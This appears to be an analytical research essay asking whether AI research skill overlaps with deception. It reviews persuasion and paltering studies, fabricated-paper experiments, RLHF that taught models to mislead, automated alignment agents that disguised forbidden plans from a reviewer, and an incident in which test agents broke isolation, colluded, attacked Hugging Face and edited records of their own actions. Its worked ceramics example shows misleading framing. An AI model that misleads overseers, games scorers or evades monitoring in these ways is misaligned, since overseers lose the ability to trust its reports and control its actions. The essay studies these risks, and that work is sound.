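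These experiments support part of the overlap argument. They show that models can represent a character's belief separately from the facts, and can retain information about the truth while stating a falsehood. This is evidence that research and deception both require an ability that models have at least in part. But none of the experiments had a model weigh rival explanations for a surprising result, so they leave open whether it would use the same mechanism for that as for lying.

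A better test would start with a model that can diagnose the failed batches and also keep up a cover story about them. Experimenters would look for the components that keep its rival explanations apart, disable them, and see whether the model also starts to contradict its cover story. They would need to check that it could still do unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, in case they had damaged the whole model. If it could still do arithmetic but mixed up the explanations and contradicted the story, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. If it confused the damp-powder and cool-furnace explanations but kept its story consistent, the two skills would be more separate than they look.

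## Scientific persuasion and manipulation

An AI that can keep its cover story consistent must also convince its supervisor that the story is true. Scientists have to convince people too, because a finding has little effect if nobody believes it. Honest and dishonest papers can have the same kinds of graphs and the same confident summary, so writing is a natural place to look for a skill that research and deception share.

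### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes persuasion as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. This definition doesn't require the communication to be truthful, so a sound proof and a dishonest sales pitch can both count as persuasion.

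Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Here it means influencing people by bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses, instead of giving them good reasons. Strategic deception must aim at a false belief, which persuasion and manipulation need not do. The AI in the materials project could try to keep the project running through persuasion, manipulation, strategic deception or any combination of the three.

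| What the AI does | Persuasion | Manipulation | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the supervisor every batch and argues that the failures deserve another month | Yes | No | No |
| Asks for the extra month late on Friday, because the supervisor agrees to things when tired | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes, truthfully, that the effect appeared in every batch of the original series, and leaves out the new ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
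| Deletes the new batches from the log before anyone reads it | No | Yes | Yes |

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) uses "paltering" to mean misleading people with true statements, which is close to what Shi and colleagues call pragmatic distortion. A fact-checker going line by line through a summary of only the original batches would find nothing to correct.

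### One result, written up twice

Suppose the AI makes five samples of the ceramic in each of three ways. Samples made with the old recipe at the usual furnace temperature have an average conductivity of 50 units. Those made with the old recipe in a hotter furnace average 57, and those made with the new recipe in the hotter furnace average 60. The standard deviation within each group is 6 units.

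An honest summary might read: "Fired at the same temperature, the new recipe conducted about 5% better than the old one (60 units against 57). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to 12 units, so the recipe may make no difference." The interval comes from

3 ± 2.31 × √(6²/5 + 6²/5) ≈ 3 ± 9.

A misleading summary in which all the numbers are correct might read: "Samples made to our new recipe conducted 20% better than samples from the standard process (60 units against 50), a promising step towards better batteries."

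| Choice | Honest version | Misleading version | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Old recipe, same temperature | Old recipe, lower temperature | The gain looks like 20% instead of 5% |
| Error bars | Interval from −6 to 12 units | None | The reader can't see that the gain may be chance |
| Framing | "May make no difference" | "A promising step" | The reader thinks about uses instead of doubts |

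The unfair baseline misleads the reader most. If the AI restored the error bars but kept that baseline, the interval would run from 1 to 19 units and the improvement would look real. It probably is real, but most of it came with the hotter furnace, and the reader would attribute it to the recipe. If the AI used the fair baseline but left out the error bars, the reader would only overrate a small gain. The framing would hardly mislead a reader who had the right numbers.

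To deliberately write either the fair version or the unfair one, the AI has to understand that a fair comparison uses the same temperature.

### Reasoning for the sake of argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly to let people convince others with arguments and evaluate the arguments others give them.

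This would explain why people mostly look for reasons to support what they already believe, a habit that suits an advocate but is a serious fault in someone trying to find the truth alone. It would also explain why people often reason better in groups. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle about cards, compared with 75% of groups. People also seem to be stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tricked participants into judging their own earlier arguments as if someone else had made them, and more than half of those who fell for the trick rejected the arguments.

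If Mercier and Sperber are right, honest scientists and manipulators use the same skill to build a case. The difference comes largely from the audience. Scientists argue in front of rivals who want to find flaws, so usually only a good case succeeds. Manipulators look for an audience that won't check the argument.

One objection is that reasoning also helps people who have nobody to convince. Louis Liebenberg, who worked with hunters in the Kalahari, argued in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that a tracker forms hypotheses about where an animal has gone and tests them against the signs on the ground. Arguing well for a wrong hypothesis would not help the hunter find the animal. Mercier and Sperber could reply that hunters often discuss the signs with each other, and that people can use an ability for things it didn't evolve to do. But if reasoning evolved partly for finding things out, then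 discovery and persuasion may be separate skills, and a scientist could be good at one and poor at the other.

The theory is about evolution, so we can't infer directly from it what an AI will learn. An AI has little need to convince anyone if its rewards come from instruments, but a great need if they often come from people's judgements, as with Cotra's Alex. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of persuasion, before they do any research. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) points out that influencing what others believe is one of the main functions of language.

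### Papers without experiments

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could write convincing papers about research that never happened. OpenAI's GPT-5 was given 25 topics in AI and told to invent the data, draw the graphs and write the papers. For each topic, GPT-5 wrote four papers with each of five strategies for making the work look better, and four more that combined all five.

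Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their overall scores. To set two acceptance thresholds, the researchers first had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The stricter threshold, a score of 7, gave an acceptance rate close to the conference's 32%. They estimated that real papers scoring above the looser threshold, 6.67, had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

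| Strategy | Accepted, stricter threshold (%) | Accepted, looser threshold (%) | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary improvements | 67.0 | 82.0 | 39.5 |
| Pick favourable baselines and leave out error bars | 32.0 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| Add precise statistics and tidy tables | 53.5 | 69.7 | 31.8 |
| Polish the writing and layout | 44.0 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
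| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4 | 53.5 | 34.1 |
| All five | 52.0 | 69.0 | 51.7 |

The highest figure, 82%, is for one strategy at the looser threshold. But even at the stricter threshold, the reviewers accepted papers with extraordinary claims about twice as often as ICLR accepted real submissions. The tricks from the ceramics example, a flattering baseline and missing error bars, were the least successful. Invented error bars worked better than missing ones, perhaps because a reviewer can easily notice an omission.

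The reviewers often noticed problems and recommended the paper anyway. When o3 raised a concern about integrity, it still gave an accepting score 26% to 52% of the time, depending on the strategy. With some strategies, o4-mini gave accepting scores to every paper it raised concerns about, but there were only a handful of these papers.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of each review, using 50 real papers and 50 invented ones. The share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%. The acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold. When the reviewers had to identify which papers were fabricated, o3 was right 67% of the time, and the other two did no better than guessing.

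The experiment does not test whether GPT-5 would invent results unprompted, because the researchers told it to invent them. The reviewers were all models and could not run code to check a result. They may also have liked the papers for reasons unrelated to the strategies. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), models wrote papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions, using predicted results in place of real ones. In head-to-head comparisons, the model reviewer preferred the model's paper 66% of the time and the human's 26%. Human reviewers did not share this preference, and Li and colleagues attribute it partly to the model reviewer's bias toward the way models write.

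Every paper in *BadScientist* used at least one strategy, so we can't compare them with plain GPT-5 papers to tell how much of their success came from style alone. Human experts may be much harder to fool. In the Kirgis study, experts rejected the agents' papers even though the agents had done real experiments.

Even so, the result counts against the overlap argument, because it suggests that this kind of deception doesn't depend on the ability to do research. GPT-5 did no research, had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them, yet it wrote papers that passed a review. It needed to write well and to know what research papers look like. A model could have both abilities long before it could carry out a research project of its own.

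The actor would struggle to keep up his act if he were asked to perform surgery. A paper only has to convince someone on one reading, but the supervisor in the materials project can ask for a sample of the ceramic. An AI that understood the science would be more likely to predict which requests it could meet and to explain away the ones it couldn't. Research ability may therefore matter more for keeping up the deception under questioning than for writing the first false report.

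### Persuading people

Experiments with human audiences also suggest that persuasion depends heavily on supplying information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

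The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible, and it worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

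In one training method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most, and the system sent that one. For the open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Another method trained the models to imitate conversations that had gone well. It increased accuracy by 4.9 points but made no clear difference to persuasion.

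The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, but false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a version of Meta's Llama to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and it was no more persuasive. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product. A model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction made the model only slightly less accurate.

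*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who are good at persuasion, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders had a strong incentive to do well, since the best could win up to £1,000, or £10 for the randomly chosen members of the public.

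| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

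In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had made things up (*r* = 0.05).

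When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These results fit Mercier and Sperber's account of how people make arguments better than their account of how people listen to them. They also give the overlap argument some support, because part of a researcher's work is finding many relevant facts and arranging them into a case. Unlike a stranger in a 14-minute chat, though, the supervisor in the materials project knows the subject and can reread the summary. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more.

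### Arguing for true and false conclusions

Training an AI to argue well for true findings might also make it better at arguing for false ones, which would be a clear case of transfer from research to deception.

Existing models can argue both for and against conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two effects was small enough to be chance.

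Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them to the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who was paid for succeeding. Claude succeeded 89% of the time when steering people to the right answer and 46% when steering them to the wrong one, compared with 85% and 35% for the humans. Claude's lead was larger when it was misleading people, although the high success rates for right answers left less room for a lead there.

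Truth still gives a persuader some advantage. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, but lowered belief in them by almost as much as before. The remaining increase seems to come largely from paltering (misleading people with true statements), since only 6% of the checked claims it made for the theories were clearly false.

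Debate experiments test whether an opponent makes this advantage larger. Two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, so the extra skill must have helped the honest side more.

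In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. Model judges again became more accurate, but not when the researchers trained a model to persuade a judge with no opponent.

Another debate experiment used questions of opinion and measured the models' beliefs beforehand. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025). If this also holds for questions of fact, a model's skill at arguing doesn't carry over completely to claims it thinks are false.

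Models trained without an opponent can learn to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval. The models became better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks themselves. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on a reading task and 18% on a programming task.

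None of these experiments trained a model only on true conclusions. Researchers could do this by rewarding a model for convincing judges of findings that other experiments had confirmed. They could then ask it to argue for findings that other experiments had failed to confirm, both against an opponent and alone, and compare it with a copy that hadn't received this training. If the model had mainly learned to produce more claims and arrange them clearly, it would probably argue better than the copy for the unconfirmed findings too.

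A model trained to do research might have learned to check each claim before making it, and that habit could make it harder for the model to manipulate people. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments, it failed to make the case in 15% of conversations. In many of these, it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

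## Security, red-teaming and alignment research

Scientists in most fields take for granted that what they study, such as how well a ceramic conducts, stays the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Security researchers can't, because attackers study each new defence and look for a way around it. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, may have the same problem if a system recognises their tests and behaves well only while it is being watched.

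Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owners' behalf to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. A bank might pay a team to try to break into its network. AI models can also be red-teamed, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that searches for kinds of user request that reliably make a model act out of character. OpenAI recommends that companies have AI agents attack their systems continuously, because staff keep changing those systems and accidentally open gaps.

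In the failed replication, the honest AI needed almost no knowledge of oversight and no skill at concealment. An AI that works on security or alignment may need to know a good deal about oversight and think hard about concealment. According to the overlap argument, deception requires little beyond the skills it shares with research. If any kind of research supplies that remainder, it is probably security and alignment research.

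### Knowledge, reasoning and habits

Work in security, red-teaming and alignment research could give a model knowledge of how oversight works, practice at reasoning as an adversary, or a habit of acting as one. People can have any of these without the others. A locksmith's apprentice may know which locks are weak without ever having thought through a burglary. A crime novelist thinks through burglaries but doesn't commit them. A teenager who tries the door of every parked car has a habit of acting as an adversary, but may know nothing about locks.

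| What the model gains | How it might appear in the materials project | What might teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of oversight | It knows that supervisors often read summaries and sample the raw data | Reading about how companies monitor AI |
| Adversarial reasoning | It can work out which check would reveal the missing batches, and when that check would fail | Looking for flaws in a monitoring scheme |
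| Adversarial habits | It starts looking for gaps in the checks whenever a task goes badly | Earning reward for getting past obstacles by any route |

The knowledge and the reasoning are skills that defenders need as much as attackers do. The habit is a disposition, and it probably depends less on the subject a model studies than on what its developers reward. A red-teaming model rewarded only for attacks that its instructions allow might become a skilled attacker that stays within those instructions, whereas one rewarded for getting past anything in its way could learn to treat its overseers as another obstacle.

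### Asking an AI to solve alignment

Yudkowsky thought that "solve alignment for us" was more dangerous to ask of an AI than an engineering task, because the work involves AI design and human psychology. An AI designing a molecular machine can spend nearly all its effort on molecules, but one working on alignment may have to consider how training shapes an AI's goals, how an AI could hide a goal that training failed to remove, and what would convince people that it had no such goal. Much of what it learns would apply to itself and its overseers.

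This argument is better than his comparison with red and blue cars because the two tasks openly share a subject, so it doesn't depend on a hidden pattern common to unlike tasks. But it is strongest for knowledge and reasoning. Working out how an AI could hide a goal doesn't give a model a goal to hide, and the model may still be clumsy at hiding one from a particular, attentive supervisor.

Joe Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks developers have a real chance of doing it safely, though they could easily fail, and he worries that human researchers working alone would be too slow. He has in mind AIs about as good as the best human alignment researchers. They would need to be safe with the abilities and opportunities they actually have, but not with unlimited power. This is his answer to the objection that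 anyone who could build a trustworthy alignment researcher would already have solved alignment.

Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which produces experimental results that people can check, from conceptual research, such as arguments about how a much more capable system would behave. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate safely, and suggests using it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. He treats sabotage by a scheming model as a serious threat to this plan.

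Yudkowsky and Carlsmith could agree that alignment research is a worse job to give a scheming AI than bridge engineering. They differ more over whether people could check the results. Yudkowsky has long doubted that people can tell a sound alignment proposal from a convincing bad one. If he is right, an AI only as clever as a good human researcher could still fool people, since a good human researcher could too.

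### Ten failures that already had tests

Developers have begun to automate the part that Carlsmith expects to be easiest. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether language models could help align themselves. Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce each of ten kinds of model misbehavior that benchmarks could already measure.

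Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, picked a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another model checked the code against the rules, which banned the use of benchmark questions and of answers copied from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score, posted the result where the other agents could read it, and started again.

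For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(trained model's score − original model's score) / (perfect score − original model's score).

They then took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is

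(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4.

A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest number.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did well in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

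For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the humans closed 20%.

The contest was uneven because the humans couldn't refine their ideas through repeated attempts, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. But starting from a human idea didn't help the agents, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

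### Did the agents have to imagine a deceptive model?

Mostly they did not. The ten failures can be sorted by who, if anyone, might be working against the researcher.

| Possible opponent | Failures |
|---|---|
| None | Agreeing with users' mistakes, making unsupported claims, social bias, revealing private information, concealing uncertainty |
| An outside attacker | Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), prompt injection (instructions hidden in what the model reads) |
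| The model itself | Deception, power seeking, reward hacking |

Even the deception task required little imagination. The benchmarks penalised Gemma-2-2B, a tiny model by current standards, for saying something it knew to be false when put under pressure. An agent could treat the model's lying as a score to reduce. It didn't have to consider how a more capable model might score well on the benchmarks and lie everywhere else, because Chen and colleagues used the secret benchmark and the simulated conversations to check for methods that only worked on the test.

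The agents' methods were also fairly conventional. Of their proposals on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

A further experiment came closer to the case that worries Yudkowsky. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues, rather than Sonnet 5, decided to reject any solution in this experiment that increased evaluation awareness, because models might behave well only in tests.

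The agents did some adversarial reasoning, though not about the models they were studying. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance, but eight disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. A strict reviewer could have given them the same reason to do this in an unrelated field, such as ceramics.

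So the experiment supports Carlsmith's view of the work he thought would be easiest, but provides little evidence about the rest. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers are dangerous in such research because flawed human judgement lets errors through. Research that is hard to supervise includes finding out how a capable model might deceive its overseers in a way nobody has thought of.

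### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, or "flag". OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were probably impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

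Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. They didn't just submit the flags, because they had read the paper introducing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check that record. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

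METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. It had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The tools labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main goal for about 60%, and the solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

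OpenAI emphasizes the answers, saying the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two accounts are partly compatible, since records of other attempts could contain both answers and clues about the scoring. But many agents already believed their task had no legitimate solution, which makes METR's account more plausible for those agents.

### Inquiry or attack?

Some of what the agents did was ordinary inquiry. Their computers sometimes restarted without warning, and an early hypothesis was that they had run out of memory. When agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free, the hypothesis lost support, and one agent set up automatic logging to distinguish between the explanations that remained. Platt would have approved. (He would have been less pleased with the agents who confidently predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data and got it wrong.)

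A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis had a similar impression of the attack. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do.

Wanting to know how a test is marked is not adversarial in itself, but these agents wanted to know so that they could make a forged success look genuine. To do that, they had to work out how the scorer would assess the evidence and how to change that evidence. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. They were investigating the scorer and reasoning as its adversary at the same time, and the two would be hard to separate.

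This is some evidence for a shared mechanism, in the loose sense that the same agents used the same planning and experimenting for both. It is weaker evidence that they could deceive people, because METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about deceiving humans. The clearest examples were harmful changes that agents submitted to Hugging Face under harmless-sounding descriptions. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system).

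The agents were not fully candid with people either. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that tried. METR's evidence was also limited, because OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate and could redact non-public information. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made them look more honest than they were.

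The agents were also wrong about the overseer they most wanted to fool. They were good at adversarial reasoning and by this stage had made a habit of it, but their knowledge of oversight came from a description of a different set-up, so they spent days trying to satisfy an examiner that didn't exist.

### Keeping research models away from these fields

A developer concerned about these risks could keep research models away from security, red-teaming and alignment work. This would barely hinder the AI in the materials project, which can study ceramics without information about AI monitoring.

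The loss would be much greater elsewhere. Alignment researchers would lose cheap help with problems like the ten that Chen and colleagues chose. Companies would lose a good way to find holes in their own defences, while attackers kept using any models they liked. A developer could limit the damage by training separate models for these fields, but then the models that knew the most about oversight would be doing safety research, where a deceptive report could do the most harm.

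The separation also seems unlikely to work, because a model kept ignorant of oversight in training can read about it later, as the agents did with the ExploitGym paper. Developers might do better to keep the details of their own checks private, since a deceiver needs those details and they are harder to look up. But secrecy can also backfire. If the agents had known that nobody would examine their records, they could have handed in their flags and would have had much less reason to attack anyone.

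Habits are the least likely to stay out of a model. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible for the attack, it found that the model had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings for unintended ways to finish a task. OpenAI's examples come from ordinary software work. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it, and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that didn't let it set the time, so it took control of the machine to change it. Neither task was about security, but both rewarded the agent for getting around a barrier.

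These examples show that a developer could remove every security task and still produce the habit, though two examples are too few to rule out that security training adds to it. The developer might also not notice the habit. After incidents involving its own models, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

OpenAI is now trying to change the habit directly by rewarding models that recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help. This seems more promising than banning a subject, and it would also be useful in a ceramics laboratory, where the broken task might be a recipe that doesn't work.

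If any of the shared skills can be separated from the rest, it is most likely adversarial reasoning. Ordinary programming gives some practice at it, because programmers have to think of ways a program could fail, but a bug doesn't change its behaviour when someone looks for it. Learning to anticipate an alert opponent may require practice against one. Experimenters could test this by training one copy of a model on security tasks and another on equally difficult software tasks with no opponent, then comparing how well each misleads a suspicious supervisor when told to try. If the copies did equally well, keeping models away from security would have major drawbacks and almost no benefit.

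A developer could also set a narrower limit, letting AIs work only on failures that already have benchmarks while people do the open-ended work on how a model might deceive its overseers. The experiment with the ten failures suggests that the permitted work would require little adversarial reasoning. But Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main obstacles to automating alignment, because an agent can't improve a score that nobody has defined. The narrower limit would leave people without AI help on the failures they understand least.

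## Whether social competition produced general reasoning

If practice against an alert opponent can teach a model to think like an adversary, it might also improve the model's general reasoning. Some biologists similarly believe that primates became intelligent mainly by dealing with one another, and that humans later applied this intelligence to tools, mathematics and science. If this social intelligence hypothesis is right, people use much the same mental abilities to outwit rivals and to do research.

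### Lemurs, gorillas and a screaming baboon

In *Lemur Social Behavior and Primate Intelligence* (1966), Alison Jolly described lemurs in Madagascar that were much worse than monkeys at handling objects but had a similarly rich social life. She argued that social life came first in primate evolution and shaped the intelligence that monkeys later applied to objects.

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes can solve difficult problems in laboratories when they seem to face few in the wild. A gorilla, for example, is surrounded by its food. Humphrey proposed that the difficult problems come from other apes. He thought Robinson Crusoe's real intellectual challenge began when Man Friday arrived, and he compared social life to chess because each move changes what the opponent will do next.

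Humphrey also believed that people apply social thinking to things that aren't social. He suspected that discoveries in fields from farming to chemistry began when people treated plants and materials as if they were partners in a relationship.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted Jolly's and Humphrey's papers in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), a collection that gave deception a larger role. They had seen a young baboon watch an adult female dig up a root and then scream as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the root.

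In a chimpanzee experiment from the 1970s, Emil Menzel showed a female called Belle where he had hidden some food. A male called Rock kept taking it from her, so she began to sit on it until he left. Rock learned to push her aside. Belle then waited further away, and Rock sometimes wandered off as if he had lost interest, then spun round when she uncovered the food.

This looks much like Humphrey's chess game, but simpler explanations are possible. The baboon may have learned that screaming near an adult with food tends to get him the food, without representing what his mother believed. Some animals with very different brains also deceive. A male cuttlefish, which has no neocortex (the layered outer part of the brain that is especially large in primates), can show a courtship pattern to a female on one side of his body while showing a female's pattern to a rival on the other.

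### Rivals, crowds and teachers

Deception and alliances are central only to the Machiavellian version of the hypothesis. In the version developed by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, usually called the social brain hypothesis, the difficulty is keeping track of many relationships. He reported in 1992 that primates with relatively large neocortices tend to live in larger groups. In the cultural version, which Michael Tomasello and his colleagues favour, humans are unusual because they are so good at learning from other people.

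The Machiavellian version supports the overlap argument most strongly. The other versions emphasize skills such as remembering 50 relationships or learning well from a teacher, which someone could have without being at all good at deceiving people.

Byrne and Nadia Corp tested the Machiavellian version in 2004 by comparing reported deceptions in 18 primate species, adjusting for how much researchers had studied each one. Species with larger neocortices deceived more often, while neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. The sample was small, and the reports were mostly anecdotes from people who may have expected more cunning from apes than from lemurs.

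In 2017, Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham published a much larger comparison, of more than 140 primate species. Diet predicted brain size better than group size or other measures of social life. After adjusting for body size and relatedness between species, they found that fruit-eaters' brains were about 25% larger than leaf-eaters' brains. Fruit provides more energy than leaves, and an animal has to remember where and when it ripens. Geladas fit this explanation well, since they live in very large groups, have fairly small brains and eat mostly grass.

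Defenders of the social brain hypothesis reply that DeCasien and her colleagues measured the whole brain, whereas the hypothesis is mainly about the neocortex. They also argue that a good diet can supply the energy a large brain needs but doesn't explain what the brain is for.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner used a mathematical model in 2018 to ask which problems would produce a brain as large as ours. In the model, growing and running a brain takes energy, but the brain also helps its owner obtain energy. The model best reproduced human brains and bodies with a mixture of 60% individual problems with the environment, such as finding food alone, 30% cooperation against the environment, and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, like that between Belle and Rock, contributed almost nothing. Cooperation alone tended to make brains smaller, because individuals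 could rely on their partners' brains. These percentages depend heavily on how the model converts skill into energy, which nobody can observe in our ancestors.

The dispute continues partly because the data are poor. In 2019, Andreas Wartel, Patrik Lindenfors and Johan Lind repeated this kind of analysis with different published measurements of brains, diets and group sizes, and the choice of measurements often changed which explanation the results supported. Social life probably contributed to primate intelligence, but the evidence that deception was the main cause is weak, especially for humans.

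### The wrong direction

Even if the Machiavellian version is correct, it means only that social competition led to general intelligence. The overlap argument depends on the reverse claim, that a mind trained on science acquires social cunning, which doesn't follow from the first.

The reverse, that training on science produces skill at deception, could still hold if three things were true. First, social competition must have produced a general ability to reason, and people must rely mainly on that ability when they deceive each other. Second, training on science must produce the same ability. Third, a mind that acquires the ability this way must be able to use it on people without much further practice.

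Byrne and Corp found a correlation between neocortex size and deception in primates, which gives some support to the idea that social competition produced general reasoning. But the correlation doesn't show which came first. They could have seen the same pattern if primates had evolved large neocortices to find fruit and later used them to deceive each other. In that case, general intelligence would have produced cunning, as in the overlap argument.

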